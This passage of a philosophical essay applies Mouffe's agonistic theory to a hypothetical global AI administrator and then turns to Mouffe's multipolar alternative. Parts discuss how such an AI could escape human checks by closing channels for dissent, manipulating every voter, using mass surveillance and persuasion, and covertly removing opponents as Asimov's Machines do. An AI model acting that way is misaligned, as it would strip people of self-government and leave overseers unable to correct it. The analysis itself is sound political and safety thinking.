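| Channel | Dissenters may organise | Not treated as mistaken or dangerous | Can win | Can change the aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Overton pluralism | No | Only if their view counts as reasonable | No | No |
| Steerable pluralism | No | Only for permitted perspectives | Only in a user's own affairs | No |
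| Distributional pluralism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals | Yes | Partly | In single cases | No |
| Elected control over objectives | Yes | Yes | With enough allies | Yes |
| Local opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes, on local matters | Only locally |
| Right to replace the administrator | Yes | Yes | With very wide support | Yes |

Pluralistic alignment scores poorly because it was not meant to distribute power. It could still make the other channels work better, for instance by helping a small group explain itself to voters. Elected control combined with opt-outs and a power to delay would come close to meeting all four requirements. Premise 3 therefore fails if it is read as a claim about what must be true of any unified order.

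### Wijlhuizen's centralised order

Wijlhuizen's Leiden master's thesis, *Hegemony, Sovereignty and Global Order* (2018), reaches a similar conclusion about human institutions. It argues that Mouffe has good reasons to accept a centralised global order if that order sets standards for contesting it legitimately and leaves room for sovereign peoples to express themselves democratically.

On the first criterion, Wijlhuizen notes that Mouffe objects to a hegemonic order only when it is presented as universal. An order could instead be presented as one arrangement among many, with rules for who may challenge it and by what means. Democratic states already work this way when they permit voting and protest but prosecute bribery and terrorism. He calls the result a "shared symbolic space", roughly meaning that opponents agree on which methods are fair.

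On the second criterion, he argues that peoples who submit to a law they made themselves remain sovereign as long as they keep the power to make a new one. Britain's departure from the European Union is one of his examples. Under an AI administrator, the equivalent power would be the right to replace it.

His argument depends on a balance of power among states. When no state can overpower the others, each has to come to terms with its rivals, and he thinks this turns enemies into adversaries. Each will also demand a voice in the common rules, and none can claim that its values are universal without antagonising the rest. Weaker groups fare less well. They can ask the powerful to justify excluding them and can form alliances, but he accepts that the powerful might ignore even a perfectly coherent argument.

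Wijlhuizen says that his conclusions hold only in a multipolar world. They don't apply to an AI administrator that nobody can resist, because it would not need to reach agreement with anyone. His theory even gives grounds for pessimism, since he holds that legal rules rest on real power and that a shift in power can lead to their renegotiation. An administrator that began under strong courts and an elected parliament might become so much more capable than those institutions that the rules no longer reflected who had the power to enforce them.

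### What could balance an AI administrator

States could keep their armies. If those armies were strong enough to defy the administrator, it would have to bargain with governments, much as Wijlhuizen's great powers bargain with one another. But it could then govern only with those governments' consent, and the order would be closer to a pact of association than a pact of submission.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes its model from James Madison, who helped design the American system of checks and balances, and proposes balancing power among AI, people, states and enterprises. Applied to a global administrator, this might mean one AI system proposing policies, another judging disputes and a third controlling the police. This division would protect dissenters only if the systems were independent of each other. Three copies of one model might all judge the valley dwellers irrational for the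 same reason.

People could also keep physical control of the machines. For example, twelve regional assemblies could each hold a key that helps to shut the administrator down. If one key were enough, any region could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the rest of the world. If all twelve were needed, a single region loyal to the administrator could block the other eleven. Requiring five might be a sensible compromise, but it would do nothing directly for 60,000 people who held no key. Unless a replacement was ready, the assemblies could hardly threaten to switch off the system that ran their hospitals.

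Rulers have usually also depended on the people they ruled as soldiers, taxpayers and workers, any of whom might refuse. That dependence has probably protected dissent at least as well as written constitutions have, and a highly automated administrator would weaken it more than any other check.

### Channels that the administrator can close

An administrator that grants a channel for dissent may also withdraw it, and this objection is hard to answer. In August 1980 strikes forced Poland's communist government to accept independent trade unions, and the largest, Solidarity, soon had about ten million members. In December 1981 the government declared martial law and interned the union's leaders, and the following year it banned the union. But the government still needed workers, so after new strikes in 1988 it returned to negotiations, and in 1989 it made Solidarity legal again. An administrator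 with automated factories and police might never have a reason to restore a channel it had withdrawn.

Human governments can close channels for dissent too, so a single AI administrator differs from them in degree, but the difference is large. To cancel an election, a government needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because some commanders would not attack the Russian parliament. If a million copies of an AI do the work of those officials and soldiers and all follow one plan, there may be no one to refuse an order.

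The AI's makers could train it to value the channels for their own sake. An administrator that reliably did so might be safer than many politicians, who have often cared more about staying in office than about fair elections. But dissenters would have to trust that the training had worked, and some would be dissenting because they distrusted the administrator's values. The administrator could also keep every channel formally open while making it useless. For example, it might win every free election because it advised every voter every day.

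The objection doesn't rescue premise 3 as Mouffe states it, because an order that could close its channels still differs from an order that has none. But it suggests that a channel is secure only if someone outside the administrator can keep it open. That conflicts with a singleton's power, as Bostrom defines it, to prevent any threat to its supremacy. An AI with that power could give the valley dwellers a hearing, a vote and even a veto, but it could also take all three away. If voters could reliably dismiss the AI, the world might still have a single government, but the voters and their institutions would be the highest authority in it.

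## Resistance to AI rule and the prevention of violence

People might turn against a global AI administrator, as Mouffe thinks they turned against American dominance, even if its makers had given them courts and a vote. They might instead prefer it to their politicians. Since nobody has lived under such a system, the evidence comes from surveys about imagined cases, small experiments, one country's AI "minister", and protests against the AI industry.

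### Surveys and experiments

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) found much less enthusiasm among 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, surveyed in November 2024. On a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"), support for AI or robots taking decisions for politicians averaged 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Nearly four in five Britons chose the lowest score. Support for AI that only helped members of parliament to decide was higher, at 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because some people in the first may have chosen AI mainly to show what they thought of politicians, and the word "robots" may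 have put people off in the second.

Pickering and colleagues found that trust in government made no clear difference to support for letting AI decide in the UK, while in Japan people who trusted the government more were also more willing to hand decisions to AI. They did not find that people who distrusted their government were keener to replace it with AI. The political scientist Pascal König used a survey in Germany and found that populists tended to oppose AI in political decision-making, and that people more committed to liberal democracy were also less willing to accept it in high-level politics. An AI administrator might therefore be unpopular both with committed liberals and with the voters who, on Mouffe's account, feel shut out by the liberal consensus.

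*Ad Machina* starts from the hypothesis that Americans would prefer their own party to AI in charge, but AI to the other party. If something similar holds between countries, a Pole who feared Russian rule might prefer an AI that belonged to nobody. Support for AI rule would then depend on what people expected the alternative to be.

People may also choose an AI and then dislike what it does. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 200 people in the UK and Germany earned money by completing tasks and could choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute it. Over 60 per cent chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they gained and on their own ideas of fairness, and they reacted very badly to divisions that fitted no principle of fairness. Only small sums were at stake, so the study is limited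 evidence of how people would react to losing a valley.

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* used an experiment with 572 people to compare decision-making by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants saw politicians alone, the existing arrangement, as the most open to citizens, and tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate. But they rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. This suggests that an AI administrator would meet less opposition if human ministers kept signing its orders, even if they could no longer refuse to.

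Pickering and colleagues warn of a political backlash if parliaments adopt AI while public confidence is low, citing Brexit as an example of what happens when governments neglect public concerns. Brexit was a vote, though, and none of these studies asked people whether or how they would resist AI rule. Most groups with much worse grievances than a low opinion of AI never rebel, so the surveys make discontent under an AI administrator seem likely but are little help in predicting violence.

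### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's online services portal, would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister has to be accountable to citizens in a way no algorithm can be.

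Rama played a video speech by the avatar in parliament on 18 September. Opposition members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They were also disputing the election that had returned Rama to office in May, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger was about AI. The academic Artan Fuga made an objection very close to Mouffe's, that putting technical rationality above political accountability risks "erasing democracy itself". But he also thought Diella was a distraction, because the opposition was arguing about an avatar when it should have been arguing about the government.

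The system has had little visible power since. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Prosecutors investigating the agency that built Diella accused senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, although Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has also taken the government to court. According to DW, she says she agreed to their use in a chatbot for a year and was not told they would be used for a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

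Rama now claims less for Diella. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that behind every public decision there must be a human institution and a named person who can answer for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). But the project continues. In November 2026 a video message from Diella introduced a new centralised procurement system, as reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. A second assistant called Gjoni is to join it soon, according to Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

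Albania's AI minister is a chatbot with no clear authority, so it can't show how people would treat an AI that really governed. The case does suggest that people judge an AI official by the people who run it. *Albania's AI minister cannot fix what citizens no longer trust*, a commentary in Social Europe, says many Albanians see the appointment as another empty gesture from a government they distrust. If the builders of a global administrator were as unpopular as Rama's government is with its opponents, claiming that the machine was incorruptible would probably not help them much.

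### Opposition to the AI industry

Opposition to AI itself has so far been mostly peaceful. In the United States, much of it targets data centres, which residents can fight in local elections, at planning hearings and in court. These are legitimate channels for dissent, and opponents sometimes win. But a person can oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having a view on whether AI should govern anybody.

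Some opponents have broken the law. In *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, Wilkins (2026) reported in August that people across the United States were risking arrest to oppose data centres in their communities. Accepting arrest is often a form of peaceful protest. In September protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Wilkins connects the attack to growing fear of an AI catastrophe and says that some people are no longer asking for regulation.

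Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argue that when companies and politicians present AI as inevitable and disruptive, some people become desperate, and that this feeds extremism. Their explanation resembles premise 4, and Mouffe says much the same about neo-liberal globalisation.

Violence against AI companies may come from fear of catastrophe rather than from blocked dissent. Someone who believes that AI will kill their children within five years has a motive for violence even if the town council listens to them and their side wins the vote on the local data centre. That fear might weaken under an administrator that had governed for twenty years without killing anyone, whereas anger at having no say might not. Nobody has separated the two motives, and a few attacks on companies would not be enough to test a prediction about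 world government.

### Could the machine become "them"?

Mouffe denies that all humanity can form an "us", because it would have no "them". An AI that ruled the world could become that "them". People opposed to a dam in their valley, a bishop who objected to the AI's rules on marriage and a general who had lost his army would want different things, but they could all say that humans should govern humans. Laclau and Mouffe, in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, call this a "chain of equivalence": groups with separate demands come to see those demands as equivalent because one opponent blocks them all. A single administrator that decided about dams, marriage and armies would block many demands at once.

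The AI administrator would also lack some of the protection that human rulers have, because it would have no compatriots. A dominant country has citizens who take pride in it, and a dominant class has families who depend on it.

Humanity might not unite, however. Some people would benefit from the administrator, including the 40 million who got their water and power from the dam. They might be grateful to it and see the valley dwellers as "them". People who attack machines have also often been angry mainly at other people. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery from 1811, were fighting employers who used it to cut wages or produce shoddy goods. Most of them had no vote and the law banned trade unions, so they fit premise 4 rather well, though the government suppressed them with troops and hangings.

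A common enemy doesn't create a lasting alliance either. Liberals, communists and Islamists all opposed the Shah of Iran in 1979, and within a few years the Islamists had crushed the other two. Opponents of an AI administrator would have to agree on what should replace it, which would revive the disagreements it had been settling for them. This is consistent with Mouffe's theory, in which such an alliance, or chain of equivalence, has to be built politically and can break. Her theory allows for a worldwide human movement against a machine without implying that one is likely.

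### An administrator that prevents all violence

Even a united humanity might be unable to fight an AI administrator. Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from arising. An AI administrator could prevent such challenges in three ways, which affect people very differently.

The AI administrator would use surveillance to stop people who still wanted to rebel. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers, yet they could not save the government. The informers could watch only some people some of the time, and people had to read their reports. An AI could monitor every conversation on Earth and arrest a would-be bomber while he was still buying the parts.

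Persuasion would change what people wanted. The administrator might talk to each valley dweller every day for years, knowing exactly which memories and friendships to appeal to, until they agreed to leave. To keep people content instead, it would leave their opinions alone and make their lives so pleasant that hardly anyone thought the dam worth fighting over.

If this works permanently, Mouffe's prediction of violence fails. She could answer that the possibility of antagonism would remain under the surface. That may be true, but a possibility that is never realized gives nobody a reason to fear a war. If she said instead that violence must eventually break out, she would be denying that this could work permanently, and the low level of terrorism in strict autocracies is a reason not to deny that too confidently.

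Mouffe has a better reply in the case of surveillance. If the administrator arrests 50,000 people a year before they can act, there may be no rebel violence, but the administrator itself is using a lot of force. It and the prisoners are still enemies. Blocked opposition would have become antagonistic, as premise 4 predicts, without becoming violent. This reply doesn't work if persuasion or contentment prevents the violence, because there might then be no prisoners and nobody who felt like an enemy.

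Persuasion raises a difficulty specific to Mouffe. A follower of Habermas can distinguish honest persuasion, which gives people reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses reasons. Mouffe can rely less on this distinction because she has written that accepting an adversary's view is more like a conversion than a rational process, and she wants politics to engage people's passions. She could object that the relationship is unequal, because the administrator converts everyone while no one can convert it. This objection would apply even if everything the administrator said were true.

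### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov described a mild form of this order in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). Four computers called the Machines direct the economies of the world's four regions. The story is set in 2052, and the Machines have ended shortages, famine and unemployment (Deseret News, 2026). Then small things go wrong. The steel industry produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule.

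The world's chief official, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a small group of influential people who oppose the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs, although he knows this would sacrifice some civil liberties. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him the ban is unnecessary. The Machines can allow for people who disobey their instructions, so the errors must be deliberate, and they are just large enough to cost the Society's members their positions. The members still have a living and lose only the power to interfere. The Machines do this because they must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that it would without them.

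Byerley and the Machines both treat the Society as an enemy, but Byerley's ban would at least be public. The Society's members would know about it and could protest, go to court or look for allies. Under the Machines, a manager who loses his post sees only that his factory had a bad year, so he can't contest the decision to remove him. Some of these managers seem to have ignored instructions on purpose, though, so they are not losing their jobs simply for their opinions.

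No one can check Calvin's account of the errors either. When Byerley asks the Machines about them, they answer that "The matter admits of no explanation". Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* points out that earlier computers helped design the Machines, so no purely human check is possible. Calvin's account is therefore only an inference, and a Machine would produce too much steel whether it was quietly removing its opponents or breaking down.

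Calvin is delighted because she thinks all conflicts can now be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable. Mouffe says such an end of politics cannot happen. Asimov's story can't prove her wrong, since he could simply stipulate that the Machines are benevolent and nearly infallible. But the story does show that an order can exclude its opponents completely without hurting them much or provoking them to fight.

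### Objections that don't depend on violence

Byerley is horrified because he thinks mankind has lost its say in its future, not because he expects a war. Mouffe can share some of his reasons, but others require premises she lacks or rejects.

One objection is that an administrator nobody can check would dominate everyone under it, even if they were content. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master is dominated in this sense.

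In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, Laclau and Mouffe distinguish subordination, oppression and domination. Subordination means that one party is subject to another's decisions. It becomes oppression when it gives rise to antagonism, and it counts as domination when someone outside the relation judges it illegitimate. By these definitions, everyone in a contented world under one administrator would be subordinate, but without antagonism they would not be oppressed. Nobody would be outside the relation to call it domination, as we can now.

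Laclau and Mouffe argue that people often accept subordination until an idea from elsewhere lets them describe it as unjust, which is why it would matter if a global administrator left no outside for such ideas to come from. In 1792, for example, Mary Wollstonecraft took the French Revolution's language of rights and applied it to women. An administrator that controlled persuasion could stop such ideas before they spread. Mouffe would surely condemn this, because she is committed to liberty and equality. But she treats those values as a political commitment that no argument can prove everyone must share. She would need something like Pettit's premise, which applies to everybody, to say that a contented society was being wronged even if it had never held those values.

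Mouffe makes the objection about self-government more directly when she complains that international bodies override citizens' right to govern themselves. The objection still needs the premise that making one's own laws is valuable even when someone else would make better ones. Calvin denies that humanity has lost anything, arguing that it never had a say in its future because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand. This is partly true, but people have sometimes learned to control such forces. Bank runs destroyed thousands of American banks in the early 1930s, but they became rare after Congress introduced deposit insurance in 1933. Under the Machines, Congress could not have done this unless the Machines allowed it.

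The remaining objection concerns errors that nobody can expose, and it owes more to John Stuart Mill than to Mouffe. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. His argument depends on the premise that there are right answers a ruler can miss, and Mouffe doubts that political questions have right answers. She could accept the premise for matters of fact, such as whether a dam will hold. An error would do unusually great harm because, as Bostrom observes, a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does.

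Preventing resistance would also destroy some of the evidence of the administrator's errors. In the valley, the administrator put each person's loss at $80,000. Suppose it moves everyone, then comforts and persuades them so skilfully that after a year none would pay $1,000 to have the valley back. Its records will make the original estimate look far too high, and it will use those records to estimate people's losses in the next valley.

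## Mouffe's multipolar alternative and its critics

Mouffe proposes a "pluralisation of hegemonies", in which several powers would divide the world between them. A single world order has no outsiders to point out its mistakes, but under this arrangement every order would have them.

### How the order would work

Mouffe imagines several large regional units with different cultures and values, and no sovereign above them. They would make "prudential agreements" without forming one moral or political community. Each side would accept an agreement because it benefits, not because it shares the other's principles. The units would make many of these pacts of association, each on a limited subject. An East Asian union and a Latin American one might sign a treaty on fishing, and each might work with different partners to track infectious diseases. If the fishing treaty collapsed, the disease treaties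 could survive.

Mouffe doesn't say how many regions there would be or who would draw their borders. But she told Oppelt that the European Union should become a "demoi-cracy", made up of many distinct peoples (*demoi*), so a region need not be a giant nation-state.

Santos (2024), in *¿Pluralizar la hegemonía o alimentar el conflicto?*, finds two versions of Mouffe's multipolar proposal. In *On the Political*, regional blocs would balance the power of the United States, and reformed international bodies would give weaker countries more of a say. In her 2010 essay, regions must also accept that other forms of democracy are legitimate. The second version demands much more, because blocs can balance each other without accepting each other's systems, as the United States and the Soviet bloc did for forty years.

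The proposal would leave room for the kind of international institution that Mouffe accepts, one with no single centre of power behind it. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, is a modest example. Without a police force, it sets rules for mail between countries, including those that may be hostile to each other.

Mouffe does not promise peace or democracy either. She grants that some of the powers, such as China, will not be democracies, though she thinks democracy might still spread everywhere in different forms. She argues that European-style multi-party competition has split politics along ethnic lines in many African countries, and that governments of national unity might work better there. That is true of some countries but not all. Ghana has many ethnic groups, and its two main parties have handed power to each other peacefully four times since 2001.

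Mouffe developed these ideas mainly between 2004 and 2014, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She still discusses world affairs, as in *Forty years after Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (Mouffe and Azmanova, 2025), which draws on many hours of conversation about the making of a left-wing intellectual and the current state of the world. But her critics have worked from the older texts, and some judge those texts by later events.

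### Panikkar's equivalents of human rights

A region could belong to Mouffe's multipolar order without adopting Western human rights, so she has to explain what would protect that region's people. She adopts Panikkar's search for "homeomorphic equivalents" from his article *Is the Notion of Human Rights a Western Concept?* (1982).

According to Mouffe, Panikkar argues that the Western idea assumes that reason can discover a universal human nature, which is different from and higher than the rest of reality. It also assumes that the individual has an absolute dignity that needs defending against society and the state, and that society should therefore be a sum of free individuals, without hierarchy. Panikkar thinks other cultures can value the person without assuming any of this, because a person need not be an "individual" in the Western sense. Mouffe also cites the French philosopher François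 Jullien's remark that classical India did not picture man as isolated from the natural world.

This could matter to the valley dwellers who refuse to sell their land for a dam. A court that protected their right to property might accept money as a fair substitute. But if they believed they owed a duty to the land, no payment could release them from it.

Mouffe gives few worked examples of an equivalent. One candidate is the duty of remonstrance in imperial China, where custom obliged certain officials to criticise the emperor's conduct. This served some of the purposes of free speech without anyone claiming a right to it. But it excluded ordinary subjects and protected critics badly. In the 1560s the Jiajing Emperor jailed an official named Hai Rui for a memorial accusing him of neglecting his duties. Remonstrance was at best a partial equivalent, which suggests that Panikkar's test is stricter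 than it sounds, because human rights protect people from their rulers, among others, and any replacement must do so too.

His method is more convincing than the claim that the assumptions behind human rights are distinctively Western. When the United Nations drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s, the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article, so she evidently thought the idea of human rights was hers to improve.

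### Schmitt's large spaces

Mouffe's regions resemble the *Großräume*, or large spaces, into which Carl Schmitt proposed dividing the world. He presented the idea in a lecture in Kiel in April 1939, about two weeks after German troops occupied Prague. A leading power would spread its political idea through each space, and outside powers would have no right to intervene there. His model was the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States warned European governments to keep out of the Americas. In 1939, his proposal meant in practice that Britain and the United States should leave central and eastern Europe to Germany.

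Mouffe and Schmitt both propose several large units with no world judge, and both oppose outside interference. But Mouffe rejects Schmitt's view of life inside the state, and she wants the regions to accept one another as legitimate, which goes beyond agreeing not to interfere. She told Oppelt that her relation to Schmitt is "a very adversarial one".

However, Mouffe's own theory makes it hard to exclude Schmitt's leading power. If every order is hegemonic, every regional order is too, and she says that pluralising hegemony requires the recognition of "a multiplicity of regional powers". In East Asia that power would presumably be China. Japan and Vietnam would want protection from it, and at present they can look to the United States. Schmitt's rule would forbid the United States to help them, and Mouffe doesn't say whether hers would.

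Recent politics looks more like Schmitt's scheme than Mouffe's. The Trump administration announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine in its 2025 National Security Strategy. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek told The Kyiv Independent that the world will be multipolar only in the sense that a few strong states will each limit the sovereignty of their smaller neighbours. He said Trump puts Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence, and Canada, Greenland, Mexico and Panama in America's. Taras (2025), in *From unipolarity to multipolarity*, adds that Washington has not abandoned the unipolar order, even though its Secretary of State has talked as if multipolarity were inevitable.

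### Shared rules or a state of nature

If small countries can't count on outside help, they need rules that the great powers will obey. Thaler argues that Mouffe can't supply such rules without giving up part of her theory. Adversaries inside a democracy can fight hard because they agree on how to fight and on who may take part. If regional powers accept common rules of this kind, Mouffe has brought back a thin form of the universalism she rejects. If they accept none, they are in a state of nature, where any of them may resort to force at any time.

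Thaler thinks human rights are the natural choice for the shared rules. Only a power that respected them would qualify as a legitimate contender. He accepts that people will always fight politically over what the rights are, but he thinks any conclusion they reach, even a temporary one, can serve as neutral ground for their other disagreements. He thinks Mouffe's call for many legitimate understandings of human rights removes one of the main barriers against antagonism. He also says she can't keep morality out of politics as she would like, because her preference for adversaries over enemies is a moral judgment about violence.

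Mouffe can reply that prudential agreements are enough, and sometimes they are. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. Neither government had to consider the other's system legitimate, and the agreement lasted through the tense years of the early 1980s.

But a prudential agreement lasts only as long as it serves the interests of the parties. In 1954 India and China adopted the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include non-aggression and non-interference. Eight years later they fought a war over their border. The principles appeared in an agreement about trade with Tibet that the two governments made without the Tibetans.

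Prudence also falls short of what Mouffe wants. A power that holds back only because it would lose too much by attacking may still see its rival as an enemy. Its restraint is enough for Bobbio's agonistic stage, but not for agonism in Mouffe's sense, which requires each side to accept the other's legitimacy. If she wants regional powers to accept one another as legitimate, she is asking all of them to follow a common rule.

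Mouffe's best answer is to admit this and deny that it does her case much harm. The Five Principles show that a common rule need not come from the West or depend on a Western idea of the individual. India and China each had their own reasons for endorsing them. A ban on conquering one's neighbours can apply to everyone and still be a political settlement that people could undo. Thaler describes human rights in a similar way, as a temporary conclusion. Mouffe would have to give up her claim to do without universal norms, but she could keep the multipolar order. She and Thaler would still disagree about how much the norms should cover, because a ban on conquest only protects states from each other, while human rights also protect people from their own state.

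### Rearmament and the terrorist

Thaler points out that Mouffe's proposal would require large-scale rearmament, which she doesn't mention. The United States was so far ahead militarily that other powers could balance it no other way, and for the weaker ones this would mean above all getting nuclear weapons. He thinks this prospect is bleak enough to make American dominance look attractive.

Mouffe could answer that a region can be a centre of power without matching other powers' arsenals. Russia had at least as many nuclear warheads as the United States in the 1990s, but few people considered it an equal power. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, but they could still form a political and economic union.

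Rearmament therefore isn't logically necessary, but fear could still cause it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in return to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A region without nuclear weapons would have to trust similar promises, and after Ukraine many governments would be reluctant to.

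Thaler also asks what a democracy on Mouffe's model should do with a terrorist who pretends to accept its rules until he attacks. Treating him as an enemy invites the argument, familiar from the "war on terror", that the ban on torture and the right to challenge detention don't apply to him. Mouffe clearly doesn't want that. But to protect him as it would an adversary, the democracy would have to follow norms that cover outsiders as well as members, and Thaler says Mouffe's suspicion of universal norms leaves her without such norms.

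Mouffe could answer Thaler's objection in a way he overlooks. A state can try a terrorist as a criminal, and its own law can protect him whether or not he counts as an adversary. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. It relied on the US Constitution, not on a worldwide consensus. A country can commit itself to protecting everyone it holds even if no other country agrees. But Thaler's objection still holds for prisoners in regions that have made no such commitment.

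### Values and regions

Hansen thinks the most serious problem is that Mouffe treats values as belonging to regions. In her earlier work with Laclau, liberty and equality for all were principles that anyone could claim, and the left's task was to win them back from liberals. But in her writing on world order, she cites Jullien's view that the final word of European culture is "liberty" and that of the Far East is "harmony".

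Hansen replies that values can have a Western history without belonging to the West. He connects Mouffe's change of mind with her shift towards treating hegemony as mere domination. On that view, liberty is something a dominant West imposes, and other regions can only submit to it or refuse it. If hegemony is instead a contest over the meaning of a shared ideal, a Korean or an Egyptian can enter the contest and win.

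He would therefore test every proposed alternative to human rights by whether it gives liberty and equality to all. Before accepting "harmony", for example, he wants to know what a government might do to individuals to restore it. He can't think of an alternative that would pass, though he leaves the possibility open.

In discussing Islam, Mouffe draws on the legal scholar Noah Feldman, who describes proposals for a state in which an elected legislature would enact religious law, in some versions supervised by judges. Feldman warns the West not to treat such a state as a threat to democracy. Hansen agrees with this warning if it is practical advice against meddling, but finds it deeply worrying if Mouffe means to support an Islamic regional power on principle.

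Iran shows what supervision can become, though its system isn't the one Feldman describes. The Guardian Council, which checks laws against Islamic principles, also vets candidates for office. In 2021 it let 7 of 592 people stand for president.

Mouffe answers part of this in her interview with Oppelt. She says it would be a mistake to claim that the French and the Germans can never stop being enemies. She also denies that democratisation requires westernisation, and she tries to avoid the phrase "modern democracy" because it suggests that the Western form is the most advanced. On this reading, liberty doesn't belong to Europe, and people elsewhere should work out their own version of democracy, as many Muslim thinkers are already doing.

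That deals with the charge that she makes conflicts between regions permanent, but it doesn't help much with disagreements inside them. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to get into the building and voted it down within hours. They did not regard political liberty as foreign. A region that had adopted harmony as its official value would have had to decide whether to treat them as legitimate adversaries or as agents of the West.

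Mouffe's domestic theory makes this problem worse. Thaler notes that Mouffe rejects legal pluralism within a democracy, which in her words "cannot allow the coexistence of conflicting principles of legitimacy in its midst". Because Mouffe tolerates conflicting principles between regions but not within one, a woman might count as an enemy in her own region for holding an idea of equality that is normal in the next.

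Mouffe could fix this with ideas she already holds. Her 2010 essay asks for recognition of "a plurality of just forms of society", so she must have some standard of justice in mind. The obvious one is liberty and equality for all, because she told Oppelt that she can't imagine more radical principles. She was talking about Western democracies, but she could extend the principles to every region and let each interpret them for itself. That would remove Hansen's main objection and much of the difference between their positions.

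### Regional powers in practice

Santos compares the proposal with what regional powers have done. He looks at BRICS, the group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, its New Development Bank, and China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure. In his view, Russia and China use such bodies to draw countries into their sphere of influence and reduce the role of the dollar. He thinks they want to replace Western predominance rather than coexist with it. He also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's military exercises around Taiwan and its dispute with the Philippines over a shoal as evidence that regional blocs don't keep the peace.

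The banks and the invasion need separate treatment. In Mouffe's account, adversaries want their own interpretation to become hegemonic, and they may try as hard as they like within the rules. A development bank that competes with the World Bank and an effort to settle trade in yuan are both good examples of agonistic struggle. BRICS isn't a regional bloc in Mouffe's sense. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in a border clash in 2020, when both countries were members.

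The invasion of Ukraine is clearly antagonism, but Mouffe can reply that her multipolar order would rule it out. The Munich Security Conference reports that scholars disagree about whether the world is now unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, so the war is not a clear test of multipolarity.

She can't use that defence too often, though, because if no violent power ever counts as part of her order, no evidence could count against it. Ukraine also shows that defining regions by culture lets powerful states claim their neighbours. Putin appeals to a shared history, while Ukraine has applied to join the European Union. Similarly, very few people in Taiwan want to live under Beijing's rule, though most speak Mandarin. Mouffe would need a rule that let a country choose its region or stay out of all of them, and every region would have to respect it.

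Santos also denies that democracy can exist without liberal institutions. He regards individual freedom and equality before the law as conditions of pluralism, not as values whose meaning is open to dispute. He argues that without parliaments and parties, conflict turns into open violence. Mouffe says she thinks "with Schmitt against Schmitt", but in Santos's view, anyone who accepts a "democracy" without these institutions is thinking only with Schmitt.

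He goes too far in saying that the meaning of these values isn't open to dispute. Courts and parties in liberal countries constantly argue about it, for instance over whether equality before the law permits reserving university places for minorities. Mouffe can also reply that peace between regions doesn't depend on democracy inside them. But she has conceded much of his argument about institutions. She told Oppelt that one can't imagine democracy without representation, and that majority rule alone could open the way to totalitarianism. She also credits the liberal tradition with protecting minorities. If she is right, a region without representation or minority rights can't count as a different kind of democracy.

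### A language that autocrats share

Krishnan (2022), in *Multipolarity, the Mantra of Authoritarianism*, argues that talk of a multipolar world helps rulers who want neither representation nor minority rights. Krishnan, a Marxist feminist, left an Indian communist party that year after three decades because of its lukewarm support for Ukraine. She is criticising the left in general, not Mouffe, but some of what she quotes is uncomfortably close to Mouffe's own words.

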